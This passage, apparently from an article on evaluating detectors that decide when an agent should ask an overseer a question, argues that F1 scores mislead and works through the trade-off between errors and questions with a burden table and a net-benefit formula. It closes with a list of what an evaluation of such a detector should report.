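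F1 scores each observation separately, so it counts a "false alarm" as an error even when it prevents later errors. The imperfect-demonstrator experiment had the opposite result, with better detection but a lower reward. Detection scores alone are therefore not enough to choose between detectors, and neither is reward alone, because it doesn't measure the overseer's time.

### Counting errors and questions together

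The earlier detector flags 60 of 1,000 observations and catches 40 of the 50 blind spots. Suppose the agent visits each observation once and meets a hazard on 20% of its visits to blind spots. If it never asks, it makes about 10 errors. With the detector, it asks 60 questions and makes about 2 errors. If it always asks, it needs 1,000 questions and makes no errors. The table combines questions and errors into a total burden, measured in questions.

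| Harm of one error | Never asks | Uses the detector | Always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 questions | 50 | 70 | 1,000 |
| 100 questions | 1,000 | 260 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 questions | 10,000 | 2,060 | 1,000 |

The detector is the best choice only if an error is as bad as roughly 8 to 470 questions. Below that range, its questions are more trouble than the errors they prevent. Above it, the two remaining errors outweigh the effort of asking every time. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure with the same logic, called net benefit:

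net benefit = share of cases correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Here each case is a visit, a flag is correct if the agent's action would have been unacceptable, and *t* is the burden of a question divided by the harm of an error. The result is compared with flagging every visit and flagging none, as in the table. The calculation treats visits as separate, so if the answers an agent receives change its path, the errors and questions should be counted from actual runs.

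### What to report about a detector

The published tables of F1 scores give neither precision nor recall. An F1 of 0.209 could mean a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.12, or the reverse. The first detector would hardly ever ask, and the second would catch every blind spot while asking needlessly most of the time. An overseer deciding whether to rely on a detector would need to know:

- the number of blind spots and safe observations in the test, how the testers chose them, and how many labels each received
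- precision and recall at the threshold the agent will use, with intervals, both per observation and weighted by visits
- the false-alarm rate, from which anyone can recalculate precision for another base rate
- the ROC area, if the aim is to compare rankings, and a calibration plot, if the agent weighs probabilities against costs
- errors, questions and reward over whole runs at several thresholds, next to agents that never ask, always ask, and ask at random equally often
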